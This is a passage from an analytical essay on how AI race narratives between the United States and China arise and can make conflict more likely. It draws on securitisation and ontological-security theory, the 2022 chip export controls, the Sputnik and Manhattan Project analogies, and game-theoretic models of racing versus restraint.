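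The corpus was coded for two kinds of security language, threat and risk. A threat comes from an adversary and calls for urgent defence. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm, with no particular enemy, and calls for precautions. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods and compromise. The code for risk appeared 1,135 times and the code for threat 383 times.

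The contrast was sharpest between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In the report, 10.7 per cent of the codings concerned military matters and 3.3 per cent concerned regulation. In the order, the proportions were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the habits of defence institutions and a belief that states are competing for power drive the language of threat. The language of risk comes from civilian departments that already have regulatory tools and fit AI into them. Most of the scientists' statements presented AI as a danger to all humanity.

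The finding about institutions is plausible but not surprising. The commission's job was to write about national security, so one would expect its report to discuss the military. The party in power may matter too. Most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, though the authors consider this evidence inconclusive. The larger limitation is that they studied what speakers said, not how audiences responded, so they found what the theory calls securitising moves but cannot tell how many succeeded.

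The consequences they describe therefore come from theory and from other people's work. They argue that threat language lets governments bypass normal decision-making and divert resources from other priorities. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. They also suggest that a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a transformative AI system. This is the article's most direct path from securitisation to war, but it is hypothetical.

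They also point out that many AI policies do not need securitisation. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and similar reporting is routine for drug companies and aircraft makers. A system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would be harder to justify as ordinary regulation.

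### Securitisation in China

Securitisation theory fits democracies best because it assumes that the securitising actor has to persuade an audience. Stritzel asks how the theory applies when that actor is a dictator, who may not need anyone's agreement. Zeng (2021) gives a partial answer in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, because it needs their effort even if it may not need their permission.

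Zeng traces this language to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival, with great-power competition making both worse. Zeng also warns that securitisation could backfire, because a more inward-looking and nationalistic policy would hurt China's AI industry.

Security language has also had a different effect on regulation in China. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders afraid of both falling behind the United States and losing ideological control. They responded with rules on generative AI. In Washington, fear of China has mostly served as an argument against such rules. So whether security language leads a government to tighten or loosen its rules depends on what the government fears.

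Zeng argues in *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security does. Forsyth, who reviewed the book in *Book Review*, finds the evidence for many different motives strong but is less convinced by Zeng's claim that the policy has no unified direction.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China.

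The securitising actors were Sullivan and the Commerce Department, and before them the National Security Commission on AI, which had called for tighter controls in 2021. The referent object was American national security. The Commerce Department said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Officials did not say that the survival of the United States was at stake, so their claim was weaker than the kind the Copenhagen School describes.

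The enabling audience is harder to identify. Congress did not vote on the controls because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already given the executive the power to impose them, so any enabling audience at home had consented four years earlier. Washington did have to win support abroad, because China could have bought more advanced chipmaking machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023, without naming China as the target, but American pressure may have mattered as much as persuasion.

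Whether the measures were exceptional depends on which part of the package one looks at.

| Part of the package | Precedent | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips and computers containing them | Washington had licensed exports with military uses since the early Cold War | The requirement covered civilian buyers throughout China |
| Control over chips made abroad with American technology | Washington had used this power against Huawei in 2020 and Russia in early 2022 | It now covered advanced computing chips for a whole country |
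| Limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories | Earlier limits concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence | They now reached commercial factories making advanced chips |
| Tighter limits on 28 listed Chinese organisations | The government had kept a list of restricted organisations since 1997 | The limits reached more foreign-made goods |

The controls were exceptional because the US government was trying to hold back the general level of computing in another large economy. Earlier controls were mostly meant to keep particular goods away from particular users. Licensing and blacklists were ordinary export policy, and the subsidies for American chip factories that Congress had passed two months earlier were ordinary industrial policy, even though their supporters also talked about security.

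The Commerce Department followed its normal procedure in issuing the rule, even though parts of it took effect on the day of its release and the rest within two weeks, and the public could comment only afterwards. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult first. From 2001 until that law passed, presidents kept the export control system running by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Those seventeen years of emergency are good evidence for the critics who think that security often works through routine.

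The chip controls are a doubtful case under the strict version of the theory, because officials did not claim that survival was at stake, did not need a new vote and did not break any rules. They are a clear case under Balzacq's looser version, because officials named a threat and designed a policy to block it.

It is also uncertain how much the language mattered. The 2018 law requires the government to justify controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so the Commerce Department would have used such language whatever its real motive. Officials may have concluded that the chips would help China's armed forces. Sullivan's speech is more revealing, because no law required him to talk about the size of America's lead. A government worried only about weapons could have tried to write narrower rules, though they would have been hard to enforce because civilian and military users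 use the same chips. Wanting the largest possible lead gave officials a reason to accept the broad rules.

The controls are a form of economic rivalry, but they could indirectly contribute to a military buildup or war by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep China weak.

### Turning a threat back into ordinary politics

Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" He wanted governments to move issues out of the security field and back into normal bargaining, a process he called desecuritisation.

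Wæver's main example is détente, the easing of tension between East and West in Europe from the late 1960s. Communist governments treated most contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, began by accepting the existing order in Eastern Europe. With less reason to fear for their survival, the Eastern governments had less of an excuse for repression, and the two sides could bargain over travel, trade and human rights. Wæver argues that this probably softened the Communist governments, though he does not claim that it brought them down in 1989. In the final crisis, no one in the ruling elites was willing to call for order in the name of security.

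Wæver also thought that people could not escape a security problem by talking about it in security terms. Environmentalists who call pollution a security threat may get attention, but they also invite the state to take charge and the public to look for an enemy. Similarly, people who warn about dangerous AI, hoping for safety rules, could find that officials interpret this as a warning about China.

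Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, from which the US government was to receive a quarter of the revenue, is a partial case of desecuritisation. A government that believed the chips threatened the country's survival would be unlikely to allow their sale in exchange for a share of the revenue, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat trading security against other goods as the mark of normal politics. But the process was very different from détente. Trump changed the policy without any shared understanding with Beijing, and many in Congress still described the chips as a threat.

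### Whether security talk lowers safety standards

The exceptional measures discussed so far target a rival. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that fear of a rival also leads a government to accept more dangerous technology at home, especially in its own armed forces.

They draw a comparison with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let society decide which to accept.

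No public body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set looser standards of their own, and have used the supposed arms race with China to justify them. In conventional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers can quantify how safe the system must be. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies use the same term when they claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability.

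A commander who sees the familiar term may assume that the system has passed the usual tests. Khlaaf and Myers West think this could leave the United States militarily weaker, with systems that enemies can manipulate and that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their subtitle refers to a self-fulfilling prophecy because a country that lowers its standards to stay ahead could fall behind as a result.

The history Khlaaf and Myers West describe complicates their argument, because Starr developed strict standards in the middle of an arms race. Fear of a rival therefore does not always lower standards. Starr's limit was also meant for civilian power stations, whose neighbours can vote and sue, so it is not an obvious guide to how armed forces treat new weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West also do not compare military standards before and after talk of an AI race began, which would be the natural test.

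Some of their doubts about AI's abilities are also out of date. They call many claims about its military value unsubstantiated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June 2026 officials and lawmakers feared China would use powerful AI in cyber operations and military decisions, and that David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months. The same year, the White House drafted its order on testing new models because it worried about what they could do to computer networks. But more capable systems strengthen the case for strict testing, since armed forces will rely on them for more tasks.

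That order also shows that security language can raise standards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly argue that safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons, which a government might require for its own protection, would also make other countries safer. Khlaaf and Myers West are most convincing about security arguments based on the fear that a rival will get the technology first. When officials instead see the technology itself as the danger, they have a reason to test it more carefully.

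Their main evidence on conflict between states comes from Gaza. They report that Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models perform poorly in Arabic. Another program estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone signals, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. These failures can kill many people, but they happened in a war that had already begun, and Israel was not in a technology race with its opponent there.

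A poorly tested system would make war between great powers more likely only if it failed before either side had decided to fight, for example by mistaking an exercise for an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West warn of strategic mistakes but do not trace such a case. If commanders knew how unreliable their systems were, their government might even become more cautious. The danger is greatest when they do not know, which is likely if safety cases no longer mean what commanders think they mean.

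## How stories of rivalry shape national identity and the image of the enemy

When American officials debate a chip control or a safety rule, they already have some idea of what China wants and what kind of country the United States is. Those ideas make some policies look sensible before anyone has argued for them. The ideas come partly from China's conduct and partly from stories, including stories about how earlier rivalries began and ended.

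### What it takes to say that a story caused a war

In *Stories of war origins* (1997), the international relations scholar Hidemi Suganami argued that there are many causal paths to war, and that explaining a particular war means telling how it came about. James Mellon's 1998 review of Suganami's book *On the Causes of War* lists the elements of such an account: a background, mechanisms that tend towards war, chance coincidences, and key moves by governments.

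The background to the First World War included the alliances and Germany's fear of growing Russian power. Mobilisation timetables were a mechanism of escalation because they put pressure on each army to move before its rival did. By chance, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near an assassin. Austria-Hungary then chose to send Serbia an ultimatum, and Germany chose to support it.

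A race narrative could be part of the background to a war, feed an escalating spiral, or give a government its motive for a key move. Kurki and Suganami (2012), in *Towards the politics of causal explanation*, count motives as causes, so a story that persuades a leader to attack is a cause of the war in the full sense, though it would never be the only one.

Suganami also separates three questions that people often confuse: what makes war possible at all, what makes it more likely, and how a particular war came about. Studying a single war can answer only the last question. Finding out whether race narratives make war more likely requires comparing cases.

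Humphreys and Suganami (2024), in *Causal Inquiry in International Relations*, add that "A causes B" describes what A will produce under the right conditions. Exercise, for example, improves mental health, though not for everyone. By the same reasoning, the Cold War does not refute the claim that race narratives cause war, even though both sides told such narratives for decades without fighting each other directly. Because defenders of the claim can always say that the conditions were wrong, they should at least be able to point to one war in which a race narrative demonstrably changed a government's decision. Even one such case would not show how often this happens, which anyone estimating the risk needs to know.

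Every explanation also emphasises some causes over others. Humphreys and Suganami borrow the philosopher David Lewis's example of a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Which of these someone calls "the cause" depends on what they want to know. A historian might single out the narrative of a race between nations because people could have told a different story but could not have changed Germany's proximity to Russia.

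Accounts that blame narratives for wars are themselves narratives. David Campbell rejected the search for causes, but argued that journalists' and scholars' claims about ethnicity helped make the Bosnian war possible. Kurki and Suganami replied that studying how our beliefs affect the world depends centrally on causal inquiry, and that evidence can favour one account over another. They treated causal explanation as a form of storytelling. By 2024, Suganami regarded narrative as only one way to present an explanation, and insisted that each causal claim in a narrative needs its own evidence, however coherent the story is.

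### How an enemy image forms and what it filters

In *National Images and International Systems* (1959), the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote that "it is always the image, not the truth, that immediately determines behavior". A country that arms against a hostile neighbour responds to the hostility it perceives. Boulding accepted that image and truth might converge in the long run, as people corrected their mistakes. Image theorists try to explain which images people form and why they are slow to correct them.

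According to the theory, people judge another country by whether its goals threaten theirs, how its power compares with their own country's, and whether its culture has the same standing. They see a country as an enemy when its goals are threatening and its power and culture are comparable to their own. They see it as a colony when it is weaker, they look down on its culture, and they hope to gain something from it. People who see a country as an enemy tend to believe that its leaders are united, cunning and aggressive but will back down if someone stands up to them, which makes firmness seem both necessary and safe.

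A race narrative encourages all three judgements that lead people to see another country as an enemy: that it wants dominance, is close behind, and has engineers as good as their own. Americans who believed that Chinese companies could only copy others' technology would have had little reason to think they were in a race.

In *Images in International Relations*, Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) used experiments to test whether people's images of other countries work as schemata, which are sets of linked beliefs that people can fill in when they know only some of them. Participants who learned some features of a country tended to infer others that fitted the same image. A story about a rival's intentions may therefore also change what people believe about its leaders or its strength, without any new evidence about either.

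Another experiment, *Images and policy preferences* (1997), comes closer to testing a story. It placed people in a simulated international conflict and used priming to vary whether they saw their side's past relationship with the opponent as hostile. Those who saw it as hostile developed more negative attitudes and chose more conflictual policies. An impression of the past was enough to change how people handled a new dispute, at least briefly and in a laboratory. Governments employ people to question such impressions, and real rivals have usually done something to earn their reputation. (Experiments that change only the name of a game separate the story from the record more cleanly.)

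Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), the classic study of how beliefs inside a government filter information about a rival, examined the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Dulles thought the Soviet Union was becoming less hostile, he attributed the change to weakness or failure and kept his low opinion of its character. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

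He had a point, because Khrushchev did want to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. But if a build-up is evidence of aggression and a reduction is evidence of weakness, no change in the size of the Soviet army could have counted as friendly.

Reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 followed a similar pattern. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and online forums in both countries discussed it. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, chips Nvidia had made less powerful so it could sell them in China under US export controls. US officials took the model's success as a sign that the controls were leaking and needed tightening, but they could also have taken a failure as a sign that the controls were working. The Chinese state news site Xinhuanet described the controls as an attempt to strangle China's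 industry, and said DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that they could hold back Chinese AI.

Forum users focused less on the enemy. Americans on Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Evidently, not everyone sees a new technology the way official narratives present it, although officials write the export controls.

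### When a rivalry becomes part of a country's identity

A long rivalry also affects how a country sees itself. Mitzen (2006) argued in *Ontological Security in World Politics* that states can become attached to a conflict because it gives them a stable sense of who they are.

Ontological security is a person's sense of being the same person over time, in a world predictable enough to act in. Mitzen argues that people without it cannot plan, because they do not know which dangers to confront and which to ignore. People get this security from routines, especially in their relations with people who matter to them, and they can become attached to routines that harm them.

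Between states, the process starts with the security dilemma. Two states that want only to be safe compete repeatedly without learning each other's motives, but each learns how the other will behave and can plan accordingly. Each also learns that the other treats it as a competitor, however it sees itself. Eventually both adopt that role and compete for the sake of competing. Mitzen writes that by then "only through conflict do they know who they are".

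This reverses the usual account of the security dilemma, in which uncertainty causes conflict and better information should reduce it. Reassurance may not work if states value the certainty that a rivalry gives them. When the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a whole class of nuclear missiles and withdrew from Afghanistan in the late 1980s, Washington at first suspected a trick. *Causes of Russian Foreign Policy Changes* reports a similar argument about Russia, that conflict with the West has strengthened Russians' collective identity.

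Mitzen uses the Cold War and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to illustrate the theory, not to test it. Testing it is difficult. The theory assumes that all states need ontological security, so that need cannot explain why only some leave their rivalries. Mitzen attributes the difference to how rigidly states hold to their routines. Inferring rigidity from the fact that a rivalry lasted would be circular, so researchers would have to measure it beforehand, for instance by how often leaders define their country by its opponent.

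Mitzen predicts that a state rigidly attached to a rivalry will not look for ways out of it or debate its rival's motives. By that standard, the United States was not rigidly attached to its rivalry with China in 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Liu and Widder wrote in November that he and Trump were about to meet again and expected to continue their dialogue on AI. But talks can themselves become routine, so their outcome matters more than the fact that they took place. Evidence against the theory would be long-standing rivals quickly accepting a good settlement without any visible struggle over their identities. The theory would gain support if a government refused such a settlement even though its leaders had no votes or money to gain by refusing.

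A country can change its policy on a territory to which it is strongly attached, as Serbia did with Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. In 2011 Vuk Jeremić, then Serbia's foreign minister, said that for Serbs Kosovo was "like the very air they breathe". Yet the government had begun to give up its claim to control the territory in EU-sponsored talks in 2010, and in 2013 it accepted the authority of Kosovo's government there without recognising Kosovo as a state. *Kosovo as Serbia's Sacred Space* finds that the official account of Kosovo's place in Serbian identity stayed intact throughout.

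Jelena Subotić argues in *Narrative, Ontological Security, and Foreign Policy Change* (2016) that leaders in a crisis emphasize the parts of a national story that fit the new policy and play down others, so that citizens can feel their country is still the same. In *Ontological Security, Civilian Power, and German Foreign Policy Toward Russia* (2018), Eberle and Handl similarly argue that governments under pressure change some parts of their story, such as their view of another country, while stressing continuity in others. If they are right, an identity narrative restricts how leaders can present a policy change more than it restricts the change itself. For example, an American president could sign an AI agreement with China and present it as American leadership.

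### Whether a state has a self to protect

Critics object that a theory of anxiety and attachment cannot apply to states, because states have no psyche. Mitzen first replies that other theories have the same problem. Scholars routinely say that states seek to survive, but it is unclear what a state's body would be, and East Germany ceased to exist without any of its citizens dying. This is a fair complaint about other theories, but it is not evidence that states feel anxiety. Physical security is also easier to describe in terms of what happens to people, since people die in wars.

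Mitzen's argument is more persuasive when it locates the need in individuals. Citizens draw part of their identity from their nation and from what distinguishes it from others. A government may act as if it had a self to protect because its citizens and officials do. Mitzen cites experiments in which people became more nationalistic after thinking about their own death. Many Labs 4, a replication project across 21 laboratories, later failed to reproduce a classic finding from this line of research, that thinking about death makes Americans favour people who praise their country.

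Mitzen also argues that the assumption explains why Dulles, Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan, who had very different personalities, all reacted to Soviet actions with similar distrust. The similarity suggests that something about the state was reproducing the distrust. However, all four also faced the same nuclear-armed opponent and answered to voters who disliked Communism, which could also explain it.

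A later article, *What's the Deal with Elites?*, focuses instead on political elites and their part in deciding what counts as a crisis. This avoids assuming that a state has a psyche, but it weakens the claim that identity sustains rivalry. If only a few hundred officials and executives are attached to a rivalry, they may be protecting their budgets and careers as much as an identity, and the rivalry might fade when others replace them.

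Scholars have raised doubts about research in their own field. Browning and Joenniemi, in *Ontological Security, Self-Articulation and the Securitization of Identity*, criticize scholars for concentrating too much on how identities stay the same. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, write that the research has multiplied since the early 2000s but seems to have reached an impasse. Neumann, in *Identity and the Outbreak of War*, observes that most work on identity and war aims at understanding and does not necessarily offer causal explanations. Ontological security remains a plausible hypothesis about why some rivalries last, but there is much less reason to think that it starts them.

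### Sputnik and the Manhattan Project as ready-made plots

Officials often interpret a new technology through a story about an old one. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions about Vietnam, Yuen Foong Khong argued that historical analogies shape how leaders judge their situation, the stakes, what they should do and their chances of success. Suganami warned in *Narratives of War Origins and Endings* (1997) that narrative is mainly useful for making sense of past events rather than predicting the future. People who announce a "Sputnik moment" are using the story of a past competition to predict how a current one will unfold.

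The American story of the space race begins with a shock, moves through public investment and ends in victory. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had funded science and language teaching. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, by contrast, described R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China in the lead. The Sputnik analogy was not new in China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee had applied it to the victories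 of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the best human Go players.

The Sputnik analogy implies that the government should quickly spend public money on research and education. Much of that may be good policy, but the comparison with R1 is poor. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, whereas R1 was a general-purpose model that Americans could download and study. R1 also ran on American-designed chips, so Washington could consider tightening its export controls; it had no similar option after Sputnik. R1 was surprising mainly because it seemed to have needed so little computing power, yet Liu and Widder report that US officials used it to argue for more energy and faster construction of data centres.

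The Sputnik analogy leaves out the mistakes that followed the launch, such as the fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist. It also implies that the race has an end, but while John F. Kennedy chose the Moon as the finish line in 1961, nobody has agreed on one for AI. Each major Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has prompted Americans to ask again who is winning.

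Comparisons to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, suggest a quite different approach: central government control, secrecy, and putting being first ahead of almost everything else. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI also aimed to be first, but would have relied on multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The name also lends prestige to projects that have little in common with the original. In November 2025 Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a plan to build an AI platform for scientific research with the help of companies and universities, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

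AI improves by degrees and private companies sell it to the public, whereas an atomic bomb either explodes or does not, and only governments wanted one. The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that secrecy and speed bring a lasting lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the project.

People who invoke the Manhattan Project seldom mention that it continued after the race with Germany was over. The scientists who first urged the American government to act feared that Germany would build a bomb before the Allies. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had never been a serious competitor. Anyone who proposes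 a Manhattan Project for AI should be able to say whether they would stop it if China turned out to be far behind.

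## How a race narrative can make itself true

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour could ruin a healthy bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought the same could happen between countries. If two governments are certain that war is coming, each answers the other's moves with defensive measures, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

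By this definition, a race narrative fulfils itself only if the rival was not already racing and starts because it notices the story or the policies that follow from it. The Manhattan Project does not qualify. It did not make Germany build a bomb, because the Germans did not know how far the Americans had got. The Soviet Union did build one after learning of the project, but fear of a Soviet bomb had not prompted the project.

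Merton doubted that correcting people's beliefs would be enough to stop self-fulfilling prophecies. Bank runs became rare in the United States after the government began to insure deposits, because depositors then had no reason to withdraw their money even if they believed a rumour that their bank was failing.

### When firmness helps and when it backfires

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two explanations of why rivals end up fighting. In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has and pushes wherever it expects little resistance. Hitler is the standard example, since each concession in the 1930s encouraged him to demand more. The spiral model describes a security dilemma, in which both sides mainly want to be safe, but each assumes the other knows this and so takes the other's build-up as a sign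 of aggression. Many accounts of the years before 1914 follow this pattern.

The two models lead to opposite advice. Threats and a strong military restrain an ambitious rival but frighten an insecure one, while concessions calm an insecure rival but tempt an ambitious one. Jervis concluded that American hawks and doves disagreed more about what the Soviet Union wanted than about how conflict works.

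The type of technology also matters. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that countries can protect themselves without alarming others when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a hospital and an army can use the same chips and often the same models.

Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), which imagines two actors who meet with no shared history. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it means and responds, and after many such exchanges each has learned to treat the other as a friend or an enemy. Like Mitzen after him, Wendt thought a long conflict changes what states want, so clearing up misunderstandings may not be enough to end it. He later distinguished enemies, who do not accept each other's right to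 exist, from rivals, who compete but accept it.

Wendt proposed that one side break the pattern by taking steps the other would find hard to dismiss, as Mikhail Gorbachev did when he withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and began to withdraw them from Eastern Europe. But Wendt accepted that a single aggressive state can force all its neighbours to arm.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model | Wendt's account |
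|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the rival | Ambition | Fear | A hostile role learned over time |
| What to do | Be firm | Reassure | Reassure repeatedly, at some cost to oneself |
| What happens if the diagnosis is wrong | Firmness frightens a rival that only wanted safety | Concessions encourage a rival that wants more | An aggressive state exploits the restraint |

People who tell a race narrative have already chosen the deterrence model, because in their story the rival is out to win.

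### How a change of belief can start a race

Suppose two countries can each race for a technology or hold back, and each government values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each government wants to hold back only if its rival does.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be at least 2/3.

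A government that puts *p* at 0.8 will hold back, because holding back is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8. If a story about the rival's ambitions lowers its estimate to 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Even if the rival had been holding back, it now does better to race too. The first government concludes that it was right all along, and each side ends up with 2 instead of 4. Merton's bank run works the same way, but with more participants.

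The size of the change in belief matters less than the starting belief. A story that lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.7 changes opinion more but does not change policy. Race narratives should therefore do the most harm when a government already partly distrusts its rival.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and stories about the rival's intentions no longer change which choice is better.

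Stories about the prize can still help cause a race, because a government that believes the winner will dominate the world may raise the value it places on winning from 3 to 5. That change would be harder to reverse than distrust. Inspectors could reassure a suspicious government that its rival is holding back, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma would see the rival's restraint as an opportunity to win.

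### Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

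They then argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should fear the race, because even winning it would be worse than mutual restraint. A rival that expected to be at America's mercy would have reason to steal the technology or attack the project. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. And whoever did control it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

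Their illustrative payoffs, in the order that fits their argument, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back against a racer. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The numbers are as arbitrary as those above, but the reasoning is general. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less trust a government needs to stay out of it.

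Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty could work even with imperfect inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that algorithms will eventually become efficient enough to run on widely available hardware.

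Another example shows how much can depend on beliefs about the rival. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent, it would stop. Anyone who tells that government that China is racing is making a claim about this probability.

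*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves open which game the countries are playing. In its model, the country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both are cautious or both accelerate, each has an even chance of being first, but a cautious country has a smaller chance, *x*, against one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game (which the report calls a coordination game) when it is smaller.

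Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating is then a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2. If the shared danger does 1 point of harm to each country, both will accelerate whatever they believe about each other. If it does 3 points of harm, caution makes sense for a country that is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be cautious too, because the required confidence is the gain from accelerating divided by the harm. A narrative that exaggerates the prize or plays down the danger raises the required confidence, and once the perceived gain exceeds the perceived harm, no amount of trust is enough.

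The countries' choices also depend on when they expect AGI. In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them. Even when the prize outweighs the danger, both countries may stay cautious if ordinary AI brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI seems far off. A story in which AGI is only a year or two away removes this reason for caution. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

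In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, a philosophy teacher calculates when a country would gain nothing by building superintelligence alone. If losing control of it is nine times as bad as winning is good, that point comes when the risk of losing control reaches 10 per cent, because a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 9 cancel out. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. But the more a country fears losing, the more confidence it needs in its rival before it will hold back.

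The post points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But a government acts on its own estimate, and officials who accept the claims about the prize while dismissing the danger will believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so it cannot represent a case where people believe a story in Washington but not in Beijing.

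### The case that the race began as a fiction

"China is racing" can mean that China wants to lead the world in AI, or that it is trying to build superintelligence first in order to gain lasting dominance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) disputes the second, stronger claim. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely, but he considers it a fiction that China has been racing to reach that point.

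The main evidence comes from Chinese plans. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through the economy, which Beijing hopes will raise growth and make up for an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term is less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies where a lead of a few months does not decide which country wins.

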